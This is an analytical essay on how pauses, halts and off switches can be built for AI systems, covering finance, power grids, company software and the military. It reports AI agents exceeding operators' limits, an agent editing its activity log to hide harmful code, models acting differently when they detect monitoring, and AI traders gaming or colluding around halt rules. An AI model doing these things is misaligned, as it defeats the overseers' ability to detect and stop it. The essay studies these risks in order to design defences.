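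Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that a footnote had already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also explain that the cost of a pause gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Traders who fear a halt rush to trade before the market reaches the threshold, but a company that judges whether it has reached its own threshold can decide that it hasn't.

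Williams and Freund were critical at first but concluded that honesty about these limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They noted that the company had kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports, though it mostly evaluates itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

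Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Competition therefore affected the policy through what the company expected its rivals to do, before it had lost any customers because of a pause.

Nine months later, on November 30, 2026, the company slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said the setbacks had been costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

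Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. This counts against the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far from their first-day peak, so the rise may have had other causes. The reaction to a six-week delay is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long one.

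The company chose to pause and can end the pause whenever it likes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked for laws that would limit the speed of development for every company. He also argued that competition can strengthen safety, because other companies become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. He gave no figures, and he has an interest in the claim.

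### Rules that bind every competitor

Slack has lasted longest where no competitor could gain by cutting it. American stock exchanges have had market-wide trading halts since 1988, although they lose business during each halt. No exchange can take customers from another by staying open, because all of them stop together. Airlines would save time if aircraft could fly closer together, but air traffic controllers apply the same separation rules to every airline. The British refund rule required all banks to start paying for scams at the same time, and they then spent more on preventing them.

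Such rules protect slack only if companies cannot choose who enforces them. Rasmussen described how, in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralized insurers and national authorities, while shipowners influenced the societies that certify ships. A shipowner who disliked one country's rules could register the ship in another. A national law on AI would face the same problem if developers could move their work abroad.

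Some slack is also unnecessary. When the United States moved to next-day settlement, for example, firms had less time to correct mistakes, but the share of failed trades did not rise. Regulators could trust that result because some trades always fail, so any harm would have shown up quickly in the failure rate.

Rasmussen made a similar distinction. An organization can count small, frequent accidents to see whether a cut did damage, but it cannot wait to count rare, catastrophic ones, so engineers test each layer of protection separately. A software company could test its reviewers this way by slipping harmless faults into a sample of changes and recording what share the people and the AI tools catch. If that share falls after the company cuts back review, it learns this before a harmful change gets through.

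## Whether buffers built for accidents hold against strategic actors

A software company that slips harmless faults into a sample of changes learns how often its reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, but not how often they would catch a change designed to get past them. Most buffers share this weakness, because their designers assumed that failures do not depend on where the threshold is. A power station breakdown causes the same shortage whether the load-shedding relays act at 59.5 Hz or 59.3 Hz, but a thief who knows that a bank checks payments above a certain amount can send smaller ones.

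Accident records therefore overstate how well a buffer will hold against an opponent. Suppose a bank holds every payment over $10,000, and those payments make up 80 percent of the money that customers send by mistake. The hold may still cover none of the money at risk from a thief. In the magnet effect, traders also respond to a threshold, but only to avoid being caught by the halt. Other people set out to defeat a buffer or to profit from it.

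### Four ways to exploit a buffer

Some people evade a threshold by staying just below it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, was withdrawing $50,000 at a time to pay hush money until his bank asked him about it in 2012. He then made at least 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000, totaling $952,000. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is a crime in the United States even when the money is legal, so the pattern of small withdrawals was evidence against him. He pleaded guilty in 2015.

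Others trigger the buffer on purpose to benefit from its effects. On China's stock exchanges, most shares could rise no more than 10 percent a day, and news that a share had reached its limit attracted small investors. The economist Wei Xiong and four coauthors (2019) studied account records from the Shenzhen exchange. Large investors tended to buy on the day a share hit its upper limit and sell the next day, and the more they had bought, the further the price later fell back. This pattern was profitable, but the records don't show what the investors intended, and some may have reacted to the limit without helping to trigger it.

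A third method is to act during the delay, before anybody can respond. On Thursday, February 4, 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders in its name, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so nobody was there to answer when New York sent questions. New York's weekend is Saturday and Sunday, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where much of the money was going.

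New York paid five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for review. Press accounts put the hold down partly to luck, because an address in the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also in the name of a company under sanctions. A bank that was passing on $20 million to Sri Lanka queried a misspelled name, and that money came back. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in Manila, which were almost empty by the time the bank there froze them. Checks still saved more than 90 percent of the money the thieves asked for, even though nobody had designed the sanctions screening to catch theft.

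The last method is to abuse the reversal. Card issuers often cannot tell whether a parcel failed to arrive, so a customer can keep the goods and claim the money back. In 2023 Amazon sued a group called REKK, accusing it of charging customers a fee to get refunds on purchases they kept, and of bribing Amazon employees to approve some of the refunds. But defending against false claims can hurt honest customers. The same year, the US Federal Trade Commission accused a company that contests chargebacks for merchants of using misleading evidence against customers with genuine complaints, and the company settled.

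### Spoofing and the 2010 crash

Traders can abuse the right to cancel an order in a similar way. A trader can withdraw an order until somebody trades against it, which protects honest traders from dealing at an outdated price. Spoofers place sell orders they plan to cancel. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and the spoofers buy from them.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house, with spoofing the E-mini futures market, including on the day of the 2010 crash. The CFTC said he kept sell orders worth about $170 million to $200 million open for more than two hours that day, at times making up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash.

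The argument that Sarao contributed to the crash is that few buyers remained that afternoon, and if other traders took his orders as real, they had a reason to hold back. But his program stopped at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) examined the order messages and concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. They thought the data fitted the regulators' original explanation. Sarao's orders may have made the market a little weaker, but nobody can say by how much.

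Spoofing, or placing fake orders, can distort the market measurements used to trigger halts. Some researchers want halts to respond to signs of disorder, such as a shortage of buy orders, instead of to price alone. Fake orders can create or hide a shortage at little cost to the spoofer, while moving the price of a large index takes real trades. A trigger that reflects a crisis more accurately may therefore be easier to manipulate.

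### Brunnermeier's case against relying on halts

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier for the Jackson Hole central banking conference in August 2026, considers how AI traders might treat such rules. It starts from a problem he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one side can predict how the other will respond but not the reverse. AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may predict people well, while people cannot translate a model's decisions into ideas they know. This goes beyond secrecy, because two human traders with different information about interest rates would understand each other's reasoning if they shared it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, and they understood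 only later how much it had helped the program win.

Brunnermeier accepts that halts have helped contain flash crashes. But people hesitate to buy into a fall they cannot explain. If nobody can interpret why AI traders are selling, buyers may stay away even after the pause. He adds that a halt rule would be "just another specification to game". AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to shut out their rivals, or prepare positions for the auction that reopens the market.

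He thinks an off switch for all AI trading would be riskier still. Computers supply most buy and sell orders, so switching them off would remove most of the people and firms willing to trade. It would also interrupt traders who had bought one asset but not yet sold another to protect themselves, and could set off demands for more collateral. He calls the switch an illusion because a regulator might be unable to use it once society depended on AI trading. He compares AI trading to electronic payments, which cash could not replace if they stopped. During the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, card payments failed, and shops that could still sell anything needed cash.

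His remedy is to divide the market into a venue for simple, slow orders from people and a faster one dominated by AI traders. If the AI venue failed, regulators could switch it off and temporarily let essential trading move to the human one. Having this fallback would make it believable that regulators would use the off switch. People would also keep trading on the human venue in normal times, so they would not lose the skill. *AI could make markets unintelligible*, a Blockworks financial newsletter, notes that the slow market might see little activity on an ordinary day and compares it to a backup site that the writer's former bank maintained at great expense.

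That lack of activity is a serious weakness. Suppose the slow venue handles 2 percent of all trading. If only a tenth of the remaining trading is urgent enough to move there during a shutdown, its volume rises to almost six times its usual level. The Brady Commission similarly worried that selling would move from New York to Chicago. The separation may also be hard to maintain. Brunnermeier expects many traders to be people working with AI, and such a person could place slow orders by hand on a program's advice.

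Brunnermeier calls his paper speculative, and it contains no formal model. Nobody has documented an AI trader triggering a halt to freeze out its rivals, so that part is conjecture. His fear about the off switch has some support from the 2010 crash, when trading firms' automatic stops removed most of the buyers at once. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's tests as evidence that AI agents can go beyond what their operators allow. Those events were observed, but in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off, not in markets.

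### Collusion without communication

Brunnermeier also warns that AI traders could manipulate prices together without exchanging a message. He cites *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulates a market where two trading programs are given an asset's value. When that value is above the price, both can profit by buying, but their purchases push the price up. Their combined profit would be highest if each bought a little less, but either could earn more in that round by buying heavily while the other held back.

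The programs could not send messages, and neither had any information about a rival. Both used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the European Central Bank researchers gave their simulated investors. The market also included random "noise" trades, a dealer who set the price, and investors who ignored news about the asset. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and continued them until the programs' behavior stopped changing, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

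Both programs learned to hold back. When there were few random trades, they earned about 10 percent more than they would have by competing, which was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. Dou and colleagues then forced one program to trade heavily for a single round to see how the other would respond.

| | Few random trades | Many random trades |
|---|---|---|
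| Response to a rival's heavy trading | Both trade heavily in the next round and lose money | None |
| Effect of more randomness on the extra profit | It falls | It rises |
| Effect of giving more weight to future profits | The extra profit rises | Almost none |

When there were few random trades, both programs learned to respond to a sharp price move by trading heavily. Because heavy trading itself moved the price sharply, this response worked something like a threat and made holding back worthwhile. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero.

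With many random trades, the cause was a learning error, the same hot stove effect that misled the Q-learning agents in the simulated fund. Here the error began with unlucky losses on heavy trading. Lucky gains did not cancel it out, because a program that overestimated an action's profit kept using that action and gradually corrected the estimate. Both programs therefore became too cautious, and their shared caution was profitable.

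Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. The dispute is partly about the word, since other traders lose the same money either way. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. Taking away information could break up a threat, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs with less memory might make more of the learning errors.

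Later work casts some doubt on the threat. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running simulated market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. In trading, the Q-learning rival did not react in the main setting. With less random trading it reacted weakly, and cheating was still profitable. This may not contradict Dou and colleagues, who found that programs learned to punish only when many investors ignored news. The trading market that Tran and Yu describe has no such investors.

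Language models punished rivals even less often. Tran and Yu tested nine models that set prices for competing firms without special training, and only one punished a rival for undercutting it. Most of the models that wrote about starting price wars never started one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical language models readily kept prices high, but a language model paired with a Q-learning program did not. This evidence comes only from simulated markets, but it supports a rule requiring variety among trading programs, which Brunnermeier also suggests. Researchers have raised concerns about collusion in electricity markets too, where a few companies sell to each other's customers day after day, but *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) presents it as a hypothesis.

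The trading programs in Dou and colleagues' simulation profit by trading less, so prices move less than they should, and a trading halt that responds to sharp price moves would never start. Brunnermeier cites the simulation for undetectable schemes in which traders push a price up and then sell to others at the top. It doesn't support that claim, because each simulated asset lasts one round and then pays what it is worth, so nobody can buy it early and resell it later.

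### What each defense costs

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to stay just below it, but only for a while. Each time somebody triggers a fixed threshold, or fails to, they learn something about where it is. Brunnermeier expects AI systems to work out any hidden rule that authorities follow consistently, and thinks the only ambiguity that lasts is "genuine randomization within announced bounds". He wrote this about central banks' decisions to rescue financial firms, but the reasoning also applies to other thresholds.

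Suppose a bank holds any payment above a threshold, and picks a new random threshold between $6,000 and $10,000 for each payment. It will hold an $8,000 payment half the time, so a thief who splits $80,000 into ten such payments has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all through. A fixed $10,000 threshold would stop none of them. The random threshold helps only if a single hold leads the bank to investigate the rest, and the thief can still avoid it by sending 14 payments of less than $6,000.

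Random thresholds also make things harder for honest users. Someone buying a used car for $8,000 cannot know whether the seller will be paid that day. In a stock market, a random halt threshold between 5 and 9 percent would force brokers to prepare for a halt from 5 percent, and investors who feared being locked in might start selling earlier. These effects may be smaller where halts are short. Clapham found that traders on two European exchanges behaved much the same whether or not they knew the threshold.

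Several independent triggers are harder to defeat than one, because an opponent has to get past all of them. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank got past its own controls but not the sanctions screening or the spelling query. More triggers also cause more false alarms. If three checks each wrongly stop 1 percent of honest payments, independently of one another, together they stop almost 3 percent. A bank with 100,000 honest payments a day would have to clear about 3,000 false alarms, instead of 1,000 with a single check.

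The checks also have to be independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can cope with naive traders as long as their mistakes are unrelated, but agents running the same model may make the same mistakes. Brunnermeier makes the same point about using AI to check AI, where a hundred nearly identical checkers are little better than one checker voting a hundred times. If an opponent finds a change that one of them misses, the others will probably miss it too.

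Limits on totals deal with splitting directly. If the bank caps all payments to new recipients at $10,000 a day across a customer's accounts, a thief gains nothing that day by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. But the bank has to know which accounts belong to the same customer, which means collecting more information about honest customers, and a thief with several false identities can still get around the cap. An attacker could also use up a shared allowance to block everyone else, so a limit that makes it harder to stay below a trigger also makes it easier to set one off on purpose.

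Of these buffers, partitions depend least on recognizing an opponent. If an agent has no connection to the payroll system, the company does not need to guess how the agent might misuse it. Partitions also prevent useful work that needs both systems, and staff who want that work done will ask for a connection. Any shared service can give agents a way across a partition, as the service for installing software did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The boundary between Brunnermeier's two markets would also give them a way across when regulators opened it, so the decision to open it would have to stay outside the AI traders' control and be hard for them to provoke.

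### When extra time helps the defender

A delay helps the defender if the harmful action cannot finish during it, and helps the attacker if the action has finished and nobody has noticed. The 30 orders that New York held were no use to the thieves, however long the review took. But while the thieves' payments sat in Manila accounts over a holiday, every extra hour gave them a better chance to move the money.

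A pause also gives an intelligent opponent time to plan. During a trading halt, an AI trader can work out how to profit from the reopening while people are still trying to find out what happened. A company can prevent this by completely shutting down an agent it controls, but an exchange cannot stop its customers from planning. Holding one suspicious payment is therefore often safer than pausing a whole market, because the bank loses little by keeping the hold in place until it has investigated.

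Reviewers using this time need evidence that the opponent has not tampered with. In the UK AI Security Institute's worst case, according to Brunnermeier, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted and edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. A reviewer relying on that record would have reached the wrong answer even with plenty of time, so the record has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. Requiring a person to approve large actions has the same limit. Brunnermeier argues that someone who cannot understand an AI's decision approves it blindly and becomes liable for it without controlling it.

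Testing a buffer in advance also gives less assurance against a strategic actor. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some AI models behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring. Researchers had set up those situations, so the experiments do not show how common this behavior is. But an agent that recognizes a drill could stop on command during the drill and not afterwards. A buffer that works without the agent's cooperation, such as a bank's hold on a payment, avoids this problem.

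A hold must also last until the people who can check the payment are at work. In the Bangladesh Bank case, the offices in Bangladesh, New York and Manila were not all open on the same day until Tuesday, February 9, five days after the thieves sent the orders. A hold that expired automatically after 24 hours would have released the money on a Friday evening, when nobody was at work in Bangladesh to identify the orders as false.

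## Proposed and existing buffers for AI, tested against the conditions that made earlier ones work

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York could hold the thieves' payment orders because every order had to pass through it and it had the authority to delay them. Few AI agents' actions pass through a checkpoint like that. Researchers and regulators have proposed several new buffers for AI, most of them modeled on trading halts. These proposals rely on conditions that exchanges meet but other settings often don't.

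### Tiered breakers for networks of agents

Some researchers at Google DeepMind think very capable AI may first appear as a network of limited agents that hire each other. One agent might collect a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them, producing a report that none could produce alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping such agents in a controlled market, with monitored gateways to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure.

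Automatic breakers in this market would monitor for signs of a cascade, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The mildest response would raise the cost of each transaction or limit the rate of the fastest agents. The strongest would pause all non-essential agent activity. The market would return to full operation only after the anomaly had been diagnosed and, if necessary, fixed.

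Higher transaction costs would discourage wasteful traffic but not a panic. Suppose each message costs a tenth of a cent. An agent that checks prices a million times a day to earn $200 would pay $1,000, so it would stop. An agent that needs 50 messages to book a hotel would pay only 5 cents. But an agent trying to withdraw $1 million from a failing fund would pay even a thousand times the fee, so stopping a run requires a rate limit or a pause.

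A pause on non-essential activity also needs a complete list of what is essential, which Texas utilities lacked when they cut power to gas wells in 2021. Where agents hire each other, an agent that seems unimportant may be supplying one that orders medicine for a hospital. Tomašev and colleagues designed the framework for future networks of agents and did not test the breakers.

### Breakers that disconnect by default

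Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers how to respond once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control. He separates accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. Accidents call for automatic breakers that people can reset quickly, because decoupling the systems should end the problem. If a system resists, he wants governments to approve each step deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

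The breakers would operate at three scales. Companies would have automatic off switches and rate limits, countries could shut down AI systems across whole sectors, and groups of countries could order simultaneous shutdowns. If a breaker fails or someone tampers with it, it should disconnect the AI system by default. Stopped systems would restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

Gruetzemacher doubts that automatic breakers are generally suited to the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power supplies, because a false alarm would do so much harm. Suppose a breaker checks for trouble once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It would cause a mistaken shutdown about every two years. If a real emergency came once a century, about 50 of every 51 shutdowns would be mistakes. That might be acceptable for one company's data center, but not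 for a country's electricity supply.

The scheme leaves out detection, although the choice between a quick reset and lasting containment depends on it. OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an early alert in June 2026, and a breaker that restarted the agents once traffic looked normal would have failed in the same way. When staff cannot tell an accident from resistance, it is safer to keep the system stopped until they can explain what happened.

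Circuit breakers do little against what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which people gradually grow more dependent on AI until they can no longer manage without it. Nothing changes suddenly enough to trigger a halt.

### The Bank of England and a halt for faulty AI

British MPs criticized the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected that description in April 2026 and said it was running simulations to test the risks.

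In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, 2026, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She did not announce a plan for one. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. A Reuters report by Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift towards rules written specifically for AI.

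The Bank's later statements have been cautious. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote on September 30 that "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions. It called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank is still studying AI traders in Project Logos, a simulation it runs with the Bank for International Settlements in which agents manage portfolios.

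The FCA told Parliament in October that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. But it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Near-miss reports could show how often firms stop an agent before it does harm, which public incident databases mostly don't record.

A halt triggered by faulty AI would be harder to run than existing halts, which respond to price moves whatever their cause. Regulators would have to know within minutes that AI models were at fault, and after the 2010 crash they took almost five months to publish their findings. It would be more practical to keep the price trigger and stop only orders from AI agents, much as South Korea's sidecar holds back program trades. Exchanges would then need to know which orders came from agents. Tomašev and colleagues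 propose giving each agent a registered identity tied to its legal owner, which could make this possible. Even then, as Brunnermeier objects, switching off AI traders could remove most of the buyers.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies to only one of the four uses of AI considered below. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in electricity supply but not trading agents or agents that run ordinary company software, and the Act excludes military systems. Separate European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

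Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties to stop a system or make it stoppable. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026, but Congress has not enacted a federal system for stopping AI.

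Perez argues that a stop button achieves little without institutions around it, and he illustrates this with an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026. A man fell, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use but no rider had the job of pressing. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

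His remedy includes a duty to keep a working stop at every place where an agent system can be halted, and emergency powers to order a stop in infrastructure such as cloud computing. Authorities and independent evaluators would also have a right to the evidence they need to decide on a stop. Because stops can fail, he adds fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

Perez also shows how people can improvise a restart. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked that method, then restored access in stages. Stop laws contain almost no provisions for this kind of restart.

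### Seven conditions

The cases in markets, grids, software and payments suggest seven conditions for pausing an automatic system safely. One is that all the activity passes through a point where it can be stopped, as share trades pass through exchanges, and another is that somebody has the authority to stop it there. A signal also has to reveal the trouble in time, which FirstEnergy's alarms failed to do in 2003. The system has to be safe once it has stopped.

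A pause only postpones the damage unless people have something useful to do during it. They need a fallback that keeps the essential service running without the AI, such as cash when card payments fail. They also need a rule for restarting, because work that builds up during a stop can overwhelm a system when it all returns at once, as happened at Microsoft in February 2026.

| Condition | Trading agents | Grid control | Company software | Military systems |
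|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point all activity passes through | Yes, on exchanges | Partly | Only if the company builds one | No |
| An authority able to stop it | Exchanges and regulators | Grid operators, for most equipment | The company, for its own agents | Each state, for its own weapons |
| A trigger measurable in time | Yes for prices, no for faulty AI | Yes for frequency, harder for voltage | Yes for totals, no for wrong but valid changes | Unreliable |
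| A safe stopped state | Mostly | Only if simple controls take over | Usually | Not under attack |
| Something useful to do in the pause | Yes | Not in the first seconds | Yes | Talk to the other side |
| A fallback without the AI | Human traders, on a smaller scale | Yes | While staff keep their skills | Crewed forces |
| A rule for restarting | Yes | Yes | Rarely one for agents | No shared rule |

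Partitions need fewer of these conditions. If an agent has no access to a system, that system stays protected even if nobody notices the agent's mistakes.

### Trading agents

Exchanges meet most of the conditions because they built halts, reopening auctions and order checks for people and simpler programs. These buffers act on prices and orders, so they also apply when an AI makes the decisions. The most useful buffer against a single faulty agent is an automatic limit at its own broker, as the Knight Capital case showed.

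Stopping an agent's orders still leaves the firm with whatever the agent has bought. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and is due to sell $10 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If the firm stops it between the two steps and the market falls 3 percent, the firm loses $300,000. A firm therefore needs a button that cancels the agent's orders and someone who can quickly take over its positions.

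Regulators still have time to require this. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, and 2 percent (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. The survey covers agents of all kinds and describes only the firms that took part.

Bank deposits are much harder to protect. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. Savers can move money out through several payment systems, and no exchange can halt all of them. If one bank froze withdrawals, agents acting for customers of other banks would have a reason to move their money before those banks froze withdrawals too.

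Weekends have often served as the pause in a bank run. In March 2023, for example, the Bank of England arranged the sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm to HSBC between a Friday and a Monday. The pause was useful because it gave officials time to find a buyer. AI agents that can send instant payments on a Saturday night would leave them less time.

### AI in grid control

Grids have excellent triggers because relays can measure frequency in a fraction of a second. A safe stopped state is the harder condition to meet. Gruetzemacher's default of disconnecting suits an agent that edits documents, but on a grid disconnecting is itself a disturbance, as happened when data centers in Virginia disconnected.

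Suppose an AI controls 4,000 MW of batteries on a grid whose reserves can replace a loss of 1,500 MW. If a breaker disconnected all the batteries while they were supplying full power, the grid would lose far more than its reserves could cover. It would be safer to keep the batteries connected and switch them to a simple rule, such as releasing more power when the frequency falls. Engineers could also divide them into three separately controlled groups of about 1,330 MW, so that stopping one group stayed within the reserve. The groups would need different software, or one faulty update could stop all three.

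Gruetzemacher cites the automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors as a model for AI breakers. Automatic shutdown worked at Three Mile Island, but the reactor still needed cooling afterward.

On a power grid, a pause is useful only during slower work such as restoring power after an outage. Grids also have a good fallback, since relays and trained operators already run them without AI agents. Companies would remove that fallback if they cut control-room staff because an AI usually did the work.

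Some devices receive commands from outside the control room. A company that manages thousands of home batteries, for example, may send commands through its own servers, and a grid operator could not stop those commands without the company's help.

### Agents that run company software

Companies can create most of the missing conditions themselves. An agent that holds passwords or access tokens can reach each service directly, so nothing it does has to pass a checkpoint. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that had found such a token. A company can instead keep the tokens in a gateway that makes the agents' calls for them and keeps count.

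The gateway can enforce a limit on deletions without judging whether each one is a mistake. If the limit were 20 an hour across all agents, the twenty-first deletion would wait for a person. Each deletion also needs a reversal window, since PocketOS lost everything in a single deletion.

Stopping one agent may leave others running. If an agent starts five helpers and each helper starts five more, there are 31 agents, and stopping only the first leaves 30 running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track every sub-process, including work an agent has delegated to others. They also want a procedure for resuming safely if the stop proves unnecessary.

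Staff can use the pause to read tamper-proof records and restore data. A software version of Gruetzemacher's safe mode could let an agent read files and propose changes but not make them. If its proposals looked sound, the company could give back its permissions for one part of the system at a time.

Maintaining a fallback may be the most expensive condition for a company to meet. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. She also mentioned Ukraine's "Power Banking" program as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions. She was concerned about cyberattacks, but a firm that has to switch off its agents faces the same problem. A second agent running the same AI model would be a poor backup because it might share the fault.

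### Military systems

In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on two sides could react to each other as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. A small clash could grow before either government had decided to fight. Regulators responded to the crash by adding trading halts, but war has no exchange or referee that can stop both sides.

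Military systems lack most of the other conditions too. Each side tries to deceive the other's sensors, so neither can trust a signal that the exchange of fire is accidental. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a missile defense that pauses during an attack lets the missiles through.

One reply to Scharre is that a state can limit its own weapons without a referee. US Defense Department policy requires autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, to stop or ask an operator. Under this policy, an armed drone boat sent to guard one harbor for six hours cannot carry a clash beyond that harbor or into the next day. But each side has a reason to loosen such limits if it expects the other to react faster.

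Another reply is that rival states have agreed on buffers before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea. Scharre himself supports this approach, and in 2021 he and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Hotlines give leaders time to talk and can keep a short clash from becoming a war, but they cannot interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts ten seconds.

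Scharre's argument is therefore strongest once fighting has begun and weaker for peacetime encounters, when neither side wants a war and both can usually withdraw safely. Even then, each force needs a careful rule for restarting its own weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a US Navy jet after the battery's crew moved the launchers from standby to ready. According to Scharre, the crew had not meant to fire, but the system was in automatic mode.

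### Complexity, speed and false confidence

Perrow warned that safety devices add new ways to fail, and some proposals for AI would add many. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would need identities, fees, reputation scores and AI judges that decide whether an agent has met its contract. They acknowledge that people might manipulate the judges.

Buffers that remove connections are the best choice. Refusing an agent access to the payroll system, for example, adds no new part. A gateway does add a part, but it can still simplify the system. If 40 agents can each reach 25 services, there are 1,000 connections to watch, and routing them through a gateway reduces that to 65. But if the gateway fails, all 40 agents stop, so this works only for a company that can manage without them for a while.

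A second objection is that buffers sacrifice the speed that justified using AI. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to have a person check every agent action, but people can check only some of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and only ten cannot be undone. If those ten are held for half an hour each, the other 990 still go through at full speed, and the agent can often do other work while it waits. Where a control has to act within milliseconds, a simple relay may be enough.

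That answer fails when the aim is to be faster than a rival. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents with thorough safety checks to be slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that it is not always possible to estimate costs and risks in advance. A rule that binds every competitor would work better. Exchanges and regulators can impose one on traders, but nobody can impose one on warring states.

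The most serious objection to an off switch is that it can create false confidence, as Knight Capital's trust in its controls showed. A company might give an agent wider permissions because it has an off switch, and so have more to lose if the switch fails. The best protection is to set the agent's permissions as though the switch did not exist, and to test the switch regularly on live systems at quiet times. The FCA has similarly told firms to stress-test their AI and plan for its failure.

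Nobody can fully rehearse a national or international shutdown, because the rehearsal would cause much of the damage of a real one. Such a breaker may still be worth having as a last resort, but governments should not use an untested breaker to justify allowing an AI system that would otherwise be too dangerous.
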